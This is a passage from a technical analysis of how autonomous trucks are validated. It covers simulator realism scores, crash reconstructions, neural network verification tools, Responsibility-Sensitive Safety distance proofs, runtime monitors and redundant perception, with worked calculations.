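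Urtasun, Waabi's founder and chief executive, recommends paired tests. Waabi records a real truck, recreates the scene in its simulator, lets the same software drive from the same starting point, and compares the two paths:

realism score = (1 − average relative distance) × 100

Waabi reports a score of 99.7%. Urtasun told Transport Topics this means that when a truck advances 30 metres, Waabi can predict where everything will be to within 10 centimetres. Each comparison lasts about 20 seconds, because no simulator can reproduce real interactions for very long.

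Paired testing is a sound method, and few developers publish any such number. But an error of 0.3% can be large enough to matter. A truck at 65 mph covers 581 metres in 20 seconds, and 0.3% of that is 1.7 metres. An error of that size would make little difference along the road, but sideways it would put the truck well over the lane line, since a trailer has only about 55 centimetres to spare on each side. The published formula does not separate the two directions.

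Waabi describes the 99.7% as an average, and an average can hide complete failures. A simulator that was wrong by 0.2% in 999 situations out of 1,000 and by 100% in the other would still score 99.7%. That one situation might be the only one that mattered. For example, the real truck might have braked for a nonexistent object when the simulated truck did not, a kind of mismatch Urtasun herself mentions.

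The five examples she shows are lane changes, an exit and merges, with scores from 99.0% to 99.8%. She calls the overall result "irrefutable evidence" of a faithful simulator, which is too strong. Jamie Shotton, chief scientist at the driverless-car company Wayve, told Transport Topics that the match was a strong result but "without technical details, its significance is unclear". Wayve is a competitor, but he is right. The score would be much more useful if Waabi published the worst cases and separate results for hard braking, heavy rain and mistakes in perception.

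A developer can check a simulation only against something a real truck has done, and nobody will crash loaded trucks into cars to test a simulator's predictions. Developers therefore have to judge the simulator's accuracy in the most dangerous situations from milder ones and from trials on a track.

### What happens when a truck drives a car's route

Researchers have far more recorded driving from cars than from trucks, so one option is to put a simulated truck in a car's place. Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Benchmarking Autonomous Driving Planning for Distributed Electric-drive Trucks*, using nuPlan, a large collection of real driving by cars. To build their benchmark, nuTruck, they removed the scenes in which the truck would not fit and replaced the car with the truck in the rest. The benchmark also calculates how the truck's weight shifts from one side to the other.

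A simulated car following collision-free paths from the recordings scored 96 out of 100. The truck scored 78, or 66 when the score included rollover risk. A controller designed to prevent rollovers raised the score of 66 to 70, but the truck then followed the paths less accurately.

Planners built for cars did worse. Plan-R1, a learned planner, scored 74 in traffic on the usual measures but 8 when the researchers included rollover risk. It chose paths that avoided every obstacle but turned too sharply for the truck, so a test that counted only collisions would have missed most of the problem. The rollover-preventing controller only partly corrected for the sharp turns, raising the score to 43.

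These numbers do not transfer directly to interstates. The simulated truck was eight metres long, weighed about 10.5 tonnes, had no trailer and could steer all six wheels separately. A loaded tractor-trailer weighs more than three times as much and can jackknife, but interstates have fewer sharp turns than the routes in nuPlan. Miao and colleagues checked their truck model against commercial simulation software, so they have not shown that it matches a real truck.

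The experiment shows that a truck developer can reuse the realistic traffic in car recordings, but not necessarily the car's path, which may be unsafe for a truck. The traffic may also be misleading, because people drive differently around a truck. They may overtake it sooner or cut in to avoid getting stuck behind it. Aurora gives a similar reason for continuing to test on public roads, where it can observe how other drivers respond when its trucks merge.

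### Aurora's reconstructed crashes

Aurora's claim that its system would have prevented 29 fatal crashes on the Dallas–Houston route is based on simulation. According to Axios' *How Dallas became the proving ground for autonomous trucks* (2023), the company began with 32 tractor-trailer crashes from 2018 to 2022 and excluded three as irrelevant to its operations. In *Preventing fatal collisions*, Beuse (2023) writes for Aurora that with the system in control, "none of these fatal collisions would have occurred".

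In all 29 crashes, the system could have been driving the vehicle that started the crash, but Beuse doesn't say how often that vehicle was the truck. In the one case he illustrates, the system stops "before a crash with the truck occurred", which suggests that it had replaced the driver of a vehicle that hit a truck. If that vehicle was a car, the simulation shows that a self-driving car would have prevented the crash, but a self-driving truck might not have.

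The reconstructions also depend on assumptions. Aurora used whatever data were available about each crash, but records of human-driven crashes rarely include what a lidar would have detected. Someone has to estimate how far away the stopped vehicle was visible and how quickly the software would have recognised it. At 65 mph, recognising it one second later uses up 29 metres of stopping distance, which can determine whether the truck narrowly misses the vehicle or kills someone.

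Aurora then varied the speeds and positions and reports "consistently strong performance", but doesn't give the number of failures. It did the same with NHTSA's crash types, and says that its system has learned from millions of these simulations and that they are a core part of validation. If Aurora used the same variations for both training and validation, good results would partly show that the system had learned the test. Aurora could settle this by reporting results on crashes it kept out of training.

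Waymo's *Replaying real life* (2021), an earlier and similar study of its cars, reports that its simulated system avoided or mitigated every crash except those in which another vehicle hit it from behind. Those exceptions make the study more useful because they show which crashes a good automated driver cannot prevent. Aurora's *Preventing fatal collisions*, a follow-up to the Texas study, describes 14 fatal crashes on Interstate 5 in Sacramento County, California, in which Aurora placed its system in various positions in the scene. This design is better because a truck also has to cope with crashes that others start.

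Better reconstructions still wouldn't reveal the crashes that only an automated system would cause. Every case in the study involved human drivers, who fall asleep, look at their phones or follow too closely. An attentive machine should prevent most of these crashes. But no record of human crashes includes a truck that carried out a steering command two and a half minutes old, as TuSimple's did, or braked hard for a shadow.

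Such crashes could kill more people than automation saves. If a system prevented every fatal crash that human drivers would have had but caused one of its own every 30 million miles, its fatal crash rate would be 3.3 per 100 million miles, about twice the human benchmark. It would still pass all 29 of Aurora's tests.

### Can a simulator surprise its makers?

Stefan Heck's objection that developers can simulate only what they have thought of is partly out of date. Liu and colleagues found a fault in Autoware that nobody had described in advance. A vehicle entering a small roundabout edged slightly into Autoware's path, and Autoware planned a new route around it and then got stuck. This happened only when the two vehicles were in a particular relative position, so a fixed list of roundabout tests could easily have missed it. The developers fixed the fault after the researchers reported it.

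The researchers had to supply only a roundabout, some vehicles and a realistic model of how people drive, and the simulation produced the combination. For a highway truck, a search could similarly find that the planner hesitates when one car merges while another brakes two lanes away, even if no engineer had thought to test the two together.

A search can still find only failures that arise from what engineers put in the simulator. Liu and colleagues' simulator bypassed perception, so it could not reveal that a network mistakes a picture of a road for the road itself. Xiao and colleagues' adversaries are all vehicles, so their search will never produce a person lying in the lane. Urtasun's example of a rare object in Waabi's simulator is a mattress flying off another truck, but an engineer has to think of the mattress before the simulator can vary its size and speed.

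Generative models can relax this limit because they learn to produce scenes from recordings, so engineers need not specify every object. They can also combine recorded features in new ways. But a model trained on ordinary driving will rarely produce extraordinary events, and when it does, nobody can be sure whether they are physically realistic or how often they occur. Liu and colleagues expect such models to make simulated sensors and drivers more realistic, but say that reproducing human driving over long periods remains a significant challenge.

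Developers still discover what a simulator lacks mainly through road driving, and they can use the simulator to make that search systematic. Before a new software version goes into service, they could simulate how often the trucks will brake hard. If the simulator predicted once every 5,000 miles, engineers should find about 100 cases in 500,000 miles of similar driving, and almost certainly between 70 and 130. If they found 200, the road would contain something the simulator lacked, and they could search the trucks' recordings for it.

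## What can be proved mathematically

A mathematical proof can cover every combination of speeds and distances in a cut-in, provided its assumptions hold. Simulation can miss a combination that causes a crash, even after a million cut-ins without one.

How useful a proof is to a truck developer depends on what it covers. A proof about a network relates its inputs to its outputs, showing for example that slightly brightening an image never changes its label. A proof about a planned path deals with positions and speeds, and can show that the truck is able to stop behind the car ahead even if that car brakes hard. A proof that the whole truck does not cause crashes in traffic would hold only if its sensors, its brakes and the other drivers all matched the mathematical model. Researchers have proved many results about networks and paths, but they cannot yet do the same for a whole truck on an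 open highway.

### How a verifier bounds a network

Many networks consist largely of units called ReLUs, which pass on a positive number unchanged and replace a negative one with zero. Take a tiny network with one input x between −1 and 1, two such units and one output:

a = max(0, x), b = max(0, −x), y = a + b

Suppose y is a steering correction and an engineer wants to prove that it never exceeds 1.5. Testing a thousand values of x would leave gaps between them. A verifier covers the whole range of x at once. Both a and b lie between 0 and 1, so y lies between 0 and 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the limit, because it allows for a and b both being 1, which can't happen.

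One remedy is to split the problem into cases. If x is positive, b is zero, and if x is negative, a is zero. In both cases y is at most 1, which proves the limit. But every unit can double the number of cases, so a network with 300 units could have 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

The other remedy is to bound each unit with a straight line. Over this range, a is at most (x + 1)/2 and b is at most (1 − x)/2. When the verifier adds the two bounds, x cancels, which gives y ≤ 1 without splitting. The most successful current tools calculate such lines layer by layer and split only where the bounds are still too loose. They also search for a counterexample, an input that violates the property.

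### From Reluplex to current tools

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) made case splitting practical for networks of useful size. Its algorithm extends the simplex method, a standard way to solve sets of linear constraints. It temporarily lets units break the ReLU rule, repairs them one at a time, and splits a unit into its two cases only when repairs don't work. The worst case is still very slow because the problem is NP-complete, meaning no known method solves every instance quickly.

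Katz and colleagues applied their verification method to 45 networks, each with 300 ReLUs, from a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. They proved, for example, that the networks always report "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away. Engineers could write down this safety property because each network has only five inputs, which describe where the two aircraft are and how they are moving.

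Verification has advanced a lot since then. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition with eight teams. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports 13 tools a year later. Some ACAS Xu properties originally took days to check, but three tools have now settled all 186 within about two minutes each. The table gives the best tool's result on six sets of problems.

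| Task | Network parameters | Proved | Disproved | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Image classification (VGG-16) | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Object detection in 52 × 52 pixel images | Reduced version of YOLOv2 | 66 | 0 | 6 |
| Traffic-sign recognition | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Object recognition under tiny camera movements | 0.5 to 7.4 million | 93 | 6 | 1 |
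| Distance to a vehicle in generated images | 0.5 to 68 million | 8 | 12 | 1 |

A network's number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard its properties are to prove. Tools can prove properties of VGG-16, which has 138 million parameters, if the set of inputs is small enough, and some of the VGG-16 problems changed only one pixel. The traffic-sign networks are far smaller, and one of them classifies 96% of German signs correctly. No tool proved any of their 45 properties, and for 36 of them the best tool found a small change to the image that altered the network's answer. Nearly all of these networks' weights are limited to plus or minus one, which saves computing power but may make them unusually fragile.

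The tools also make mistakes. The organisers penalised eight of the 13 for wrong answers or missing counterexamples, including the winner once and the fourth-placed tool 94 times. Many tools also analyse the network as if its arithmetic were exact, but a computer rounds at every step, so a result very close to the limit can change with the hardware or software. A truck developer would therefore want a proof that a second, simpler program can check. The organisers hope to require such proofs eventually.

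### Why this does not prove that a stalled truck is seen

Most proofs about vision networks start from one image and cover small changes to it. Typically, each brightness value may change by up to 2/255 of its range, or less than 1%. A cloud passing in front of the sun changes an image much more than that. Driving ten metres closer to a stalled truck does too, because pixels at the truck's edge switch from road to trailer.

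A colour image of 52 × 52 pixels has 8,112 brightness values, so the number of proofs needed to cover every possible image in steps of this size would have more than 14,000 digits. Nearly all of those images would be noise, but leaving them out would require defining a stalled truck in pixels, which is as hard as defining a pedestrian. The survey *Safety of autonomous vehicles* (2023) identifies this need for a precise mathematical statement of the task as a central difficulty in verifying AI systems.

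Robustness is also different from correctness. If a network labels a white trailer as sky, a verifier may be able to prove that it will keep doing so under every small change to the image.

Two of the competition's problem sets come closer to the physical world. One moves the camera instead of changing pixels arbitrarily, but only by distances such as a hundredth of a millimetre, which a truck at 65 mph covers in about a third of a microsecond. In the other, a second network generates images of a vehicle at a chosen distance, and the task is to determine whether the network being verified estimates that distance correctly. A truck developer needs to know something similar, but each proof covers only a small range of distances and only images that the generator can produce. If the generator never learned to draw an overturned trailer, the proof doesn't cover one. The largest images are 64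 × 64 pixels.

Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, but this makes them less accurate. Ladner and colleagues list a classifier trained to withstand changes of 2/255 that gets 84% of a standard set of small images right, and a verifier could prove the answer robust for 66%. The same design trained to withstand changes of 8/255 gets only 57% right, and the provable share falls to 35%. A truck that missed more vehicles would be worse overall, even if its answers about the rest could be proved.

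### A safe distance with a proof

Proofs about planned paths avoid these problems by covering only what happens after perception. The best-known example is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which researchers at the driver-assistance company Mobileye proposed in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017). RSS turns the legal duty of reasonable care into mathematical rules, such as not hitting anyone from behind and not cutting in recklessly.

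The rule about following distance is the easiest to derive. Suppose a truck follows a car in a single lane and the car suddenly brakes as hard as it can, at a rate b_car. The truck needs a response time ρ before it brakes, and in the worst case it is still accelerating at a rate a during that time. It then brakes at a rate of at least b_truck until it stops. If the truck's speed is v_t and the car's is v_c, they travel

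truck: v_t ρ + aρ²/2 + (v_t + aρ)²/(2b_truck)

car: v_c²/(2b_car)

The truck needs a gap at least as large as the difference between these distances. If both are travelling at 29 m/s (65 mph), the truck responds in 0.5 seconds and accelerates at 0.5 m/s² until then, and the braking rates are 4 m/s² for the truck and 8 for the car, the calculation is

d = 14.6 + 106.9 − 52.6 ≈ 69 metres

This is about 2.4 seconds of driving.

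The proof that the truck never hits the car divides the drive into periods. While the gap is larger than d, there can be no collision. If the gap falls below d, the truck must respond as described, and d is just large enough for that response to prevent a collision. Either the gap becomes safe again or the truck stops, and the same argument applies to the next period, so the result holds for a drive of any length. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) verifies the rule with KeYmaera X, a program for machine-checked proofs about moving systems, and extends the guarantee to executable code.

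The rule gives a minimum distance, and a truck should normally stay further back. If the truck were exactly 69 metres behind the car and the car slowed gently, the gap would become unsafe and the truck would have to brake at 4 m/s². That is close to an emergency stop for a loaded truck, and it endangers whoever is behind.

### What the distance assumes

The gap depends heavily on the braking rates, as the next table shows for the same speeds and response time.

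| Situation (illustrative) | Truck braking, m/s² | Braking of vehicle ahead, m/s² | Gap needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 4 | 8 | 69 m |
| Loaded truck with good brakes | 4.6 | 8 | 55 m |
| Overheated brakes, or an empty trailer with poor traction | 3 | 8 | 105 m |
| 6% downhill slope | 3.4 | 7.4 | 84 m |
| Wet road that halves both rates | 2 | 4 | 123 m |
| Truck on a wet patch, car already on dry road | 2 | 8 | 176 m |
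| Car with unusually strong brakes | 4 | 10 | 79 m |

Suppose the truck keeps the 69-metre gap, but its brakes have overheated and it slows at 3 m/s² instead of 4. If the car ahead makes an emergency stop, the truck hits it at about 33 mph. The proof is still valid, but its assumption that the truck would brake at 4 m/s² was false.

The gap also depends on the response time. The lag in the air brakes alone could use up the half-second, leaving no time for the software to recognise that the car is braking. With a response time of one second, the gap grows from 69 metres to 85. *Vision Zero* (2019) generalises the rule so that engineers can replace constant braking with a braking profile, which for a truck could include the gradual build-up of air pressure.

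In *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019) found a further gap in the original formula. It compares where the two vehicles end up, but they can collide before either has stopped if the one behind has better brakes. Suppose a truck travelling at 29 m/s is behind an overloaded truck travelling at 24 m/s, and the first can brake at 5 m/s² but the second at only 3 m/s². The original formula gives a safe distance of 4 metres, but the faster truck needs 14 metres because it closes in on the other while both are braking. The original proof assumed that the vehicle in front brakes harder, which is usually true when a truck follows a car but often false when it follows another truck.

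A developer could protect itself by always assuming the worst. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that if the car ahead could stop instantly, the truck would have to treat it as stationary. The gap in the original example would then be 122 metres, and other drivers would keep moving into it. The researchers want regulators to set the braking and response values, since these determine what drivers may assume about each other.

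### Computing everywhere another vehicle could be

Reachability analysis is more general than RSS, which reduces each situation to one worst case. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) defines reachability analysis as computing every state a system can reach within a limited time and checking whether any is unsafe. For a truck, this means computing all the positions nearby vehicles could occupy and checking that the planned path avoids them.

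These sets grow quickly. Suppose a car in the next lane is travelling at 29 m/s and could brake at up to 8 m/s² or accelerate at up to 3 m/s². After t seconds, its possible positions span 5.5t² metres of road plus the length of the car, until the point when it could have stopped. Excluding the car's length, that is 5.5 metres after one second, 22 after two and almost 50 after three. A truck that avoided the whole stretch could hardly ever change lanes next to another vehicle.

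The computer also has to finish these checks in time. *Online monitoring for safe pedestrian-vehicle interactions* (2019) gives the usual deadline as 10 to 100 milliseconds, during which a truck at 65 mph travels up to three metres. It cites a demonstration in which a real car, a Cadillac SRX, ran such checks during lane changes, so computing speed is not the main obstacle.

The harder problem is that the truck can be too cautious to merge. Suppose it is 21 metres long and will merge only if it has its 69 metres in front and leaves two seconds, or 58 metres, for the car behind. It needs a gap of 148 metres. If vehicles in the target lane pass every two seconds on average, they are about 58 metres apart, and a 148-metre gap is rare. A human truck driver signals, starts to move over and relies on somebody to make room. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues use a similar example to argue that a car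 that never inconveniences anyone would block traffic.

*Better Safe Than Sorry* (2024) makes the method less cautious by pairing every planned path with a fail-safe path and requiring only the fail-safe path to avoid all the positions other vehicles could reach. The vehicle can then follow a more ambitious plan while it still has a safe way out. This approach is more difficult to apply to a truck, because its fail-safe path often ends with a long vehicle stopped in a traffic lane.

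Another way is to assume that other drivers obey the law. *Fully Automated Verification of Linear Time-Invariant Systems against Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2023) computes everywhere a car could go, then removes the movements that would break a traffic rule, such as a ban on overtaking. *SanDRA* (2025) applies similar predictions to the driving decisions of a large language model. It guarantees no collisions as long as the other vehicles obey the assumed traffic rules and move as its models assume. These assumptions make ordinary driving possible, but on a highway they can exclude wrong-way drivers, who are among the most dangerous people a truck could meet.

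### Learned controllers and trailers

Some recent work connects proofs about neural networks with proofs about driving. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) proves that a set of control decisions is safe for driving straight on a highway among cars of varying speed. Engineers can then verify that a neural network always chooses one of those decisions, or check its choices while it drives. The guarantee does not cover lane changes, but it has no time limit, while many other methods cover only a few seconds.

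The 2026 competition included a comparable set of 12 problems, each combining a small learned safety function with its controller and a model of the system it controls. The best tools settled all 12, showing that six of the safety functions worked for every state in the permitted range and six did not. This was possible because the state consists of only two to six numbers. A learned driving policy that works from a list of 50 vehicles has hundreds of inputs, and an end-to-end system has millions.

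A path that keeps the tractor in its lane may not keep the trailer there, so trailers need their own proofs. *Spatiotemporal Tube-Based Safety-Certificate for Autonomous Navigation of Articulated Vehicles* (Faruqui, Das and colleagues, 2026) surrounds the tractor's planned path with a moving region and calculates where each trailer could be if the joint swung to its limit in either direction. If the last trailer could leave the road corridor, the method shifts or shrinks the tractor's region. It certifies the route if an adjustment within the permitted limits keeps that trailer inside the corridor.

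If a trailer's axles are L metres behind the joint, a swing of angle θ moves them sideways by L sin θ. If L is 12 metres, a five-degree swing moves them by about a metre, nearly twice the 55 centimetres a trailer has to spare on each side of a highway lane. Even if the tractor were perfectly centred, the swing would have to stay below about 2.6 degrees for the trailer to stay in its lane.

The certificate therefore depends on a reliable limit for the trailer's swing, which the trailer exceeds in a jackknife. Faruqui and colleagues model the geometry of the linked vehicles but not sliding tyres or obstacles, and they tested the method only in simulation. The method could help a developer check in advance whether a long combination fits through a narrow interchange, but it is not evidence about emergency braking on a wet road.

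### How much a conditional proof is worth

Supporters of formal methods argue that a proof removes a whole class of errors. The RSS distance holds for every combination of speeds, including ones no engineer has considered. A proved stopping-distance rule could have stopped PlanT 2.0 at the blocked roads in *Fail2Drive*, because the planner received the position of every obstacle.

A proved rule can also remain valid after a software update, whereas evidence from road miles carries over only in part. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues add that a simulator that matches reality for one planner may not match it for the next, because the new planner might behave oddly and confuse human drivers. RSS does not depend on how the planner works. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) describes it as treating each vehicle as a black box and imposing a contract on it. A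 developer could retrain the network as often as it liked, provided the truck's system design enforced the contract.

*Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (Hasuo, 2022) presents the main benefit as breaking safety down into concrete conditions that people can check. This is convincing because engineers cannot directly test whether a truck "drives safely", but they can measure whether it brakes at 4 m/s² with a given load.

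Critics reply that these conditions contain most of the difficulty. If the perception system mistakes a trailer for open road, the planner won't keep a distance from it and can hit it while obeying every rule. When a Cruise robotaxi misjudged where an articulated bus ended, even a correct distance formula would have used the wrong position. Koopman and colleagues add that measurements always contain some error, so there is always some chance that several bad readings in a row will cause a crash.

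Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues recognised this and proposed a separate, statistical argument for perception. It requires at least two independent subsystems to be able to detect every object. They claim that about 100,000 hours of recorded driving would then be enough to support a target of one death per billion hours. That figure depends on the subsystems failing independently, so the perception part of the safety argument is no stronger than other statistical evidence, even though the planning part is a theorem.

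RSS also aims only to stop the automated vehicle from causing crashes. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that no rule can prevent every crash, since a car surrounded by others cannot escape if one of them swerves. A driverless truck could follow the rules perfectly and still fail to achieve a positive risk balance because it brakes unexpectedly and is hit from behind more often than human-driven trucks.

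Koopman and colleagues want to keep the proofs but limit the assumptions behind them. They suggest dividing the operational design domain (ODD) into small parts, such as dry and flat or wet and downhill, each with its own braking values and proof. The truck could then keep a gap of 69 metres on a dry road and 123 on a wet one, instead of always keeping the larger gap. The remaining uncertainty is whether the truck has correctly recognised which part it is in.

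The developer has to measure that uncertainty. Suppose that once every 10,000 miles a vehicle ahead brakes so hard that the truck needs its whole safe distance, and that the assumptions about grip, brakes or distance are wrong in one of every 1,000 such cases. The truck would then crash once every 10 million miles. If one in ten of those crashes killed someone, this cause alone would produce a fatal crash every 100 million miles, a rate nearly two-thirds of the human benchmark. To show with 95% confidence that the assumptions fail no more than once in 1,000 such cases, the developer would need about 3,000 cases without a failure, or 30 million miles of driving.

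## Limiting how far the network must be trusted

Nobody can inspect a large network well enough to rule out dangerous mistakes, so developers try to design trucks in which fewer of them cause crashes. They surround the learned parts with simpler ones, such as coded rules and runtime monitors, which engineers can specify and test in the ordinary way. A safe-distance rule also needs such a component to enforce it on the road.

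### One lane change in Aurora's system

Urmson (2024), Aurora's chief executive, uses a lane change in *Aurora's Verifiable AI Approach to Self-Driving* to explain why coded rules are not enough. The choice is easy if the next lane is empty or a vehicle is alongside. But if the truck would have to cut into another driver's following distance, the right choice depends on details, such as whether that driver has slowed slightly to make room. Urmson argues that no simple set of requirements can express the right answer.

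Suppose a truck is approaching a vehicle stopped on the shoulder, with a car a little way behind in the next lane. Bagnell (2024), in *AI Alignment*, calls Aurora's design for such decisions "proposer-ranker". The software first proposes many paths, such as slowing down in its lane, changing lanes now, or changing lanes after the car passes. It leaves out any path the truck could not physically drive.

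A learned function then gives each path a reward, and the formula shown earlier for a classifier's scores converts these rewards into probabilities. Aurora trains the function to make the paths that expert drivers chose as probable as possible. If staying has a reward of 1, changing now has 2 and waiting has 0, their probabilities are 24%, 67% and 9%, and the truck would change lanes now. For situations that experts have rarely met, Aurora's annotators label the preferred behaviour in virtual tests.

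The invariants also apply at the ranking stage. One is that the truck must not avoid an expected collision by causing a new one. If the car behind speeds up so that changing lanes would cause a crash, this rule should exclude the lane change despite its high reward, and the truck stays in its lane and slows down. The software repeats the whole process many times a second.

An invariant supports an argument by induction. If the truck is on the roadway now, and every path the software chooses keeps it there until the next decision, the truck never leaves the roadway. Engineers can check this without understanding why the learned function prefers one path to another. But the argument requires that at every decision, at least one proposed path satisfies all the invariants. If a car spins across the highway and every proposed path breaks an invariant, the software needs another rule for choosing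 the least harmful path, and engineers need separate evidence that this rule works.

Bagnell says many invariants cover rare situations, such as wrong-way traffic, where learning from examples is weakest. In ordinary traffic, the truck relies mostly on the learned ranking. A rule can forbid a collision, but it's much harder to write a rule to determine whether moving into a small gap will make the driver behind brake hard.

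### Checking the steps separately

Aurora also wants engineers to be able to inspect the steps that lead to a truck's decision. Bagnell (2024), in *AI Transparency*, gives the example of a truck that fails to move at a green light. Engineers can find out whether it missed the light, misread the colour, expected another car to run a red light or simply chose badly. If a single network with no readable intermediate results had made the mistake, they could only add training data, retrain it and hope the mistake did not recur.

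Bagnell claims that testing predictions separately requires exponentially less data than testing them in combination. Suppose a decision depends on five predictions, each of which has to work in 20 kinds of situation. Testing each prediction separately takes 100 cases, while testing every combination takes 20⁵, or 3.2 million.

Testing predictions separately saves work only if errors in one don't depend on conditions that matter for another. On a wet highway, spray from one truck can hide the brake lights of the next, so separate tests of spray and brake lights would miss the problem. Bagnell also acknowledges that inspection has limits, since engineers may learn that the system classified a traffic light as red without learning why.

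### Networks trained together

Waymo trains the parts of its model together, but the model also produces intermediate results that ordinary software can check. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving*, from December 2025, describes one component that combines camera, lidar and radar data and another that interprets unusual scenes, such as a burning vehicle beside a clear lane. A third uses their output to predict how other road users will move and to generate a path for the car. The components exchange lists of numbers that people can't readily interpret, but the model also outputs objects and the road layout in readable form. A separate onboard validation layer checks the paths the model generates.

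This layer's value depends on where it gets its information. According to Waymo, the component that generates the path also produces signals for validating it. If the layer relied only on objects detected by the model it was checking, it could reject a path through a detected car but not one through a car the model had missed. Waymo doesn't say what other information the layer uses.

Waabi is the clearest example of the end-to-end approach in trucking. Waabi's *Redefining safety* describes its driving system as "end-to-end trained" and "fully interpretable", and Waabi has elsewhere called its software "modular". These labels are compatible because a developer can train separate parts together. For example, an earlier research system from Urtasun's group, described in *End-to-End Interpretable Neural Motion Planner*, uses lidar data and a map to detect objects, predict their movements and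 score each position the vehicle could take. It then samples physically possible paths and chooses the one with the best score. This resembles Aurora's proposing and ranking, except that a single training process shapes every step.

### What the dispute is about

The case for training the modules together is that they may optimise the wrong things when trained separately. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* that a perception module can improve its detection score without helping planning much, and that its output can omit information the planner needs. For example, an object list might reduce a pickup carrying a loose mattress to a box with a speed. In a jointly trained system, driving errors can also be used to correct the perception module, so it can learn to pass on information about the loose mattress.

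Waabi also claims a practical benefit. FreightWaves' *Waabi proves autonomous truck generalization with Volvo Autonomous Solutions* reports that software trained only on a Peterbilt truck drove a Volvo without retraining, despite the Volvo's different sensor positions and controls. Urtasun says such a switch typically takes the industry more than a year of engineering. If others can confirm the result, this is a considerable advantage. Waabi still has to validate the software on the new truck, showing how far away it recognises obstacles from the new sensor positions and how well it stops the truck.

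The main objection to end-to-end systems is that they offer fewer places to inspect and test. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) describes them as simpler, with fewer components, but considers their lack of interpretability a significant challenge. Guan and colleagues add that the causes of failures are harder to find when developers train everything together, and that public evidence of safety still consists mostly of benchmark scores. Urmson, who is selling the alternative, predicts that developers of pure end-to-end systems will patch one fault after another with extra code. He also predicts that systems called "end-to-end" will not be purely so in practice, and the descriptions from Waymo and Waabi support this.

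The remaining disagreement is about how much the driving decision depends on the intermediate results that engineers can read. In a jointly trained model, the planner might work from numbers other than the object list and ignore a stalled truck that the list correctly includes. Waabi says it can see "exactly why a decision was made". One way to test this strong claim would be to delete the stalled truck from the intermediate results and see whether the planned path changes as expected.

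Guan and colleagues note that even with separate modules, correct intermediate results do not guarantee a safe action. *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (2026) predicts that current methods of approving modules separately will reach their limits, and proposes a hybrid that keeps readable interfaces. For validation, readable results and an independent checker probably matter more than whether the developer trained the parts together.

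### What a runtime monitor can add

A monitor can reject a plan that leaves the drivable area, breaks the speed limit or brings the truck too close to another vehicle. A simpler planner then takes over, for example to brake or keep the lane. Guan and colleagues warn that a monitor that is too strict can leave the vehicle stuck, while one that is too loose adds little protection.

Suppose a learned driving policy produces a dangerous plan once per 100,000 miles. Suppose also that its monitor catches 99% of these plans but brakes needlessly once per 10,000 miles. Over 10 million miles, the monitor would stop 99 dangerous plans, let one through and brake needlessly 1,000 times. If one needless braking in 500 caused a crash, the false alarms would cause two crashes. The monitor would still be well worth having, but its false alarms would be a bigger danger than the one plan it missed. Guan and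 colleagues therefore want researchers to report what triggers their monitors, how often they intervene and how this affects the driving.

In *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety*, Popov, Strigini and colleagues (2025) make a quantitative case for monitors. Their simulated car moves randomly between eight states, defined by whether it is at an intersection, whether it is travelling faster than 15 m/s (34 mph) and whether it has to brake for a hazard. They used recordings of human driving to estimate how often the car changes state, then varied the failure rates they could not measure.

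With perfect perception and a policy that failed once per 100,000 hours spent responding to hazards, the car had more than a 3% chance of an accident in 9,100 hours, or about a year of non-stop driving. With a policy ten times as reliable, the chance was well below 1%. When the policy was perfect but perception initially overlooked one hazard in 1,000, the chance was only about 0.2%. When both could fail, the chance of an accident still depended mostly on the policy's failure rate.

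Popov and colleagues consider a 3% chance of an accident poor safety, but whether it is depends on how severe the accidents are. The chance of a serious accident was 1.2%, or about one per 28 million miles at the 60 km/h average speed they mention. Human-driven trucks have an injury crash every 2.7 million miles and a fatal one every 63 million, so the result could be better or worse than human driving.

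The finding about perception depends on the model's generous assumption that the car would detect every overlooked hazard after a short delay, averaging 0.8 seconds in fast driving between intersections, and that no accident could happen before then. The finding is therefore no evidence about a truck that never detects a trailer. The driving data also came from roads with speeds up to 80 km/h, well below highway speed.

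The argument for monitors still holds for bad decisions about hazards that the system has detected. To show with 95% confidence that a policy fails no more than once per million hours of responding to hazards, a developer would need three million such hours without a failure. If the policy produced a dangerous plan no more than once per 10,000 hours and the monitor missed no more than 1% of those plans, together they would meet the same target. The developer could show this by testing the policy for about 37,000 hours without a dangerous plan and the monitor on about 370 dangerous plans without a miss. But those plans would have to resemble the ones the policy produces.

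### How much redundancy helps

Developers can also add a second perception channel, for instance one that uses lidar alongside one that uses cameras. Suppose each fails to detect a stopped vehicle once in 10,000 encounters. If their failures are independent, both fail together once in 100 million. If a share β of each channel's failures comes from a cause that affects both, and each fails with probability p, then

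joint failure probability = βp + (1 − β)²p²

| Share of failures with a common cause | Both channels fail |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 100 million encounters |
| 0.1% | 1 in 9 million |
| 1% | 1 in 990,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 100,000 |
| 60% | 1 in 17,000 |

If 1% of failures share a cause, joint failures become about 100 times as frequent as they would be if all failures were independent. A third channel would hardly help if the same cause affected it too.

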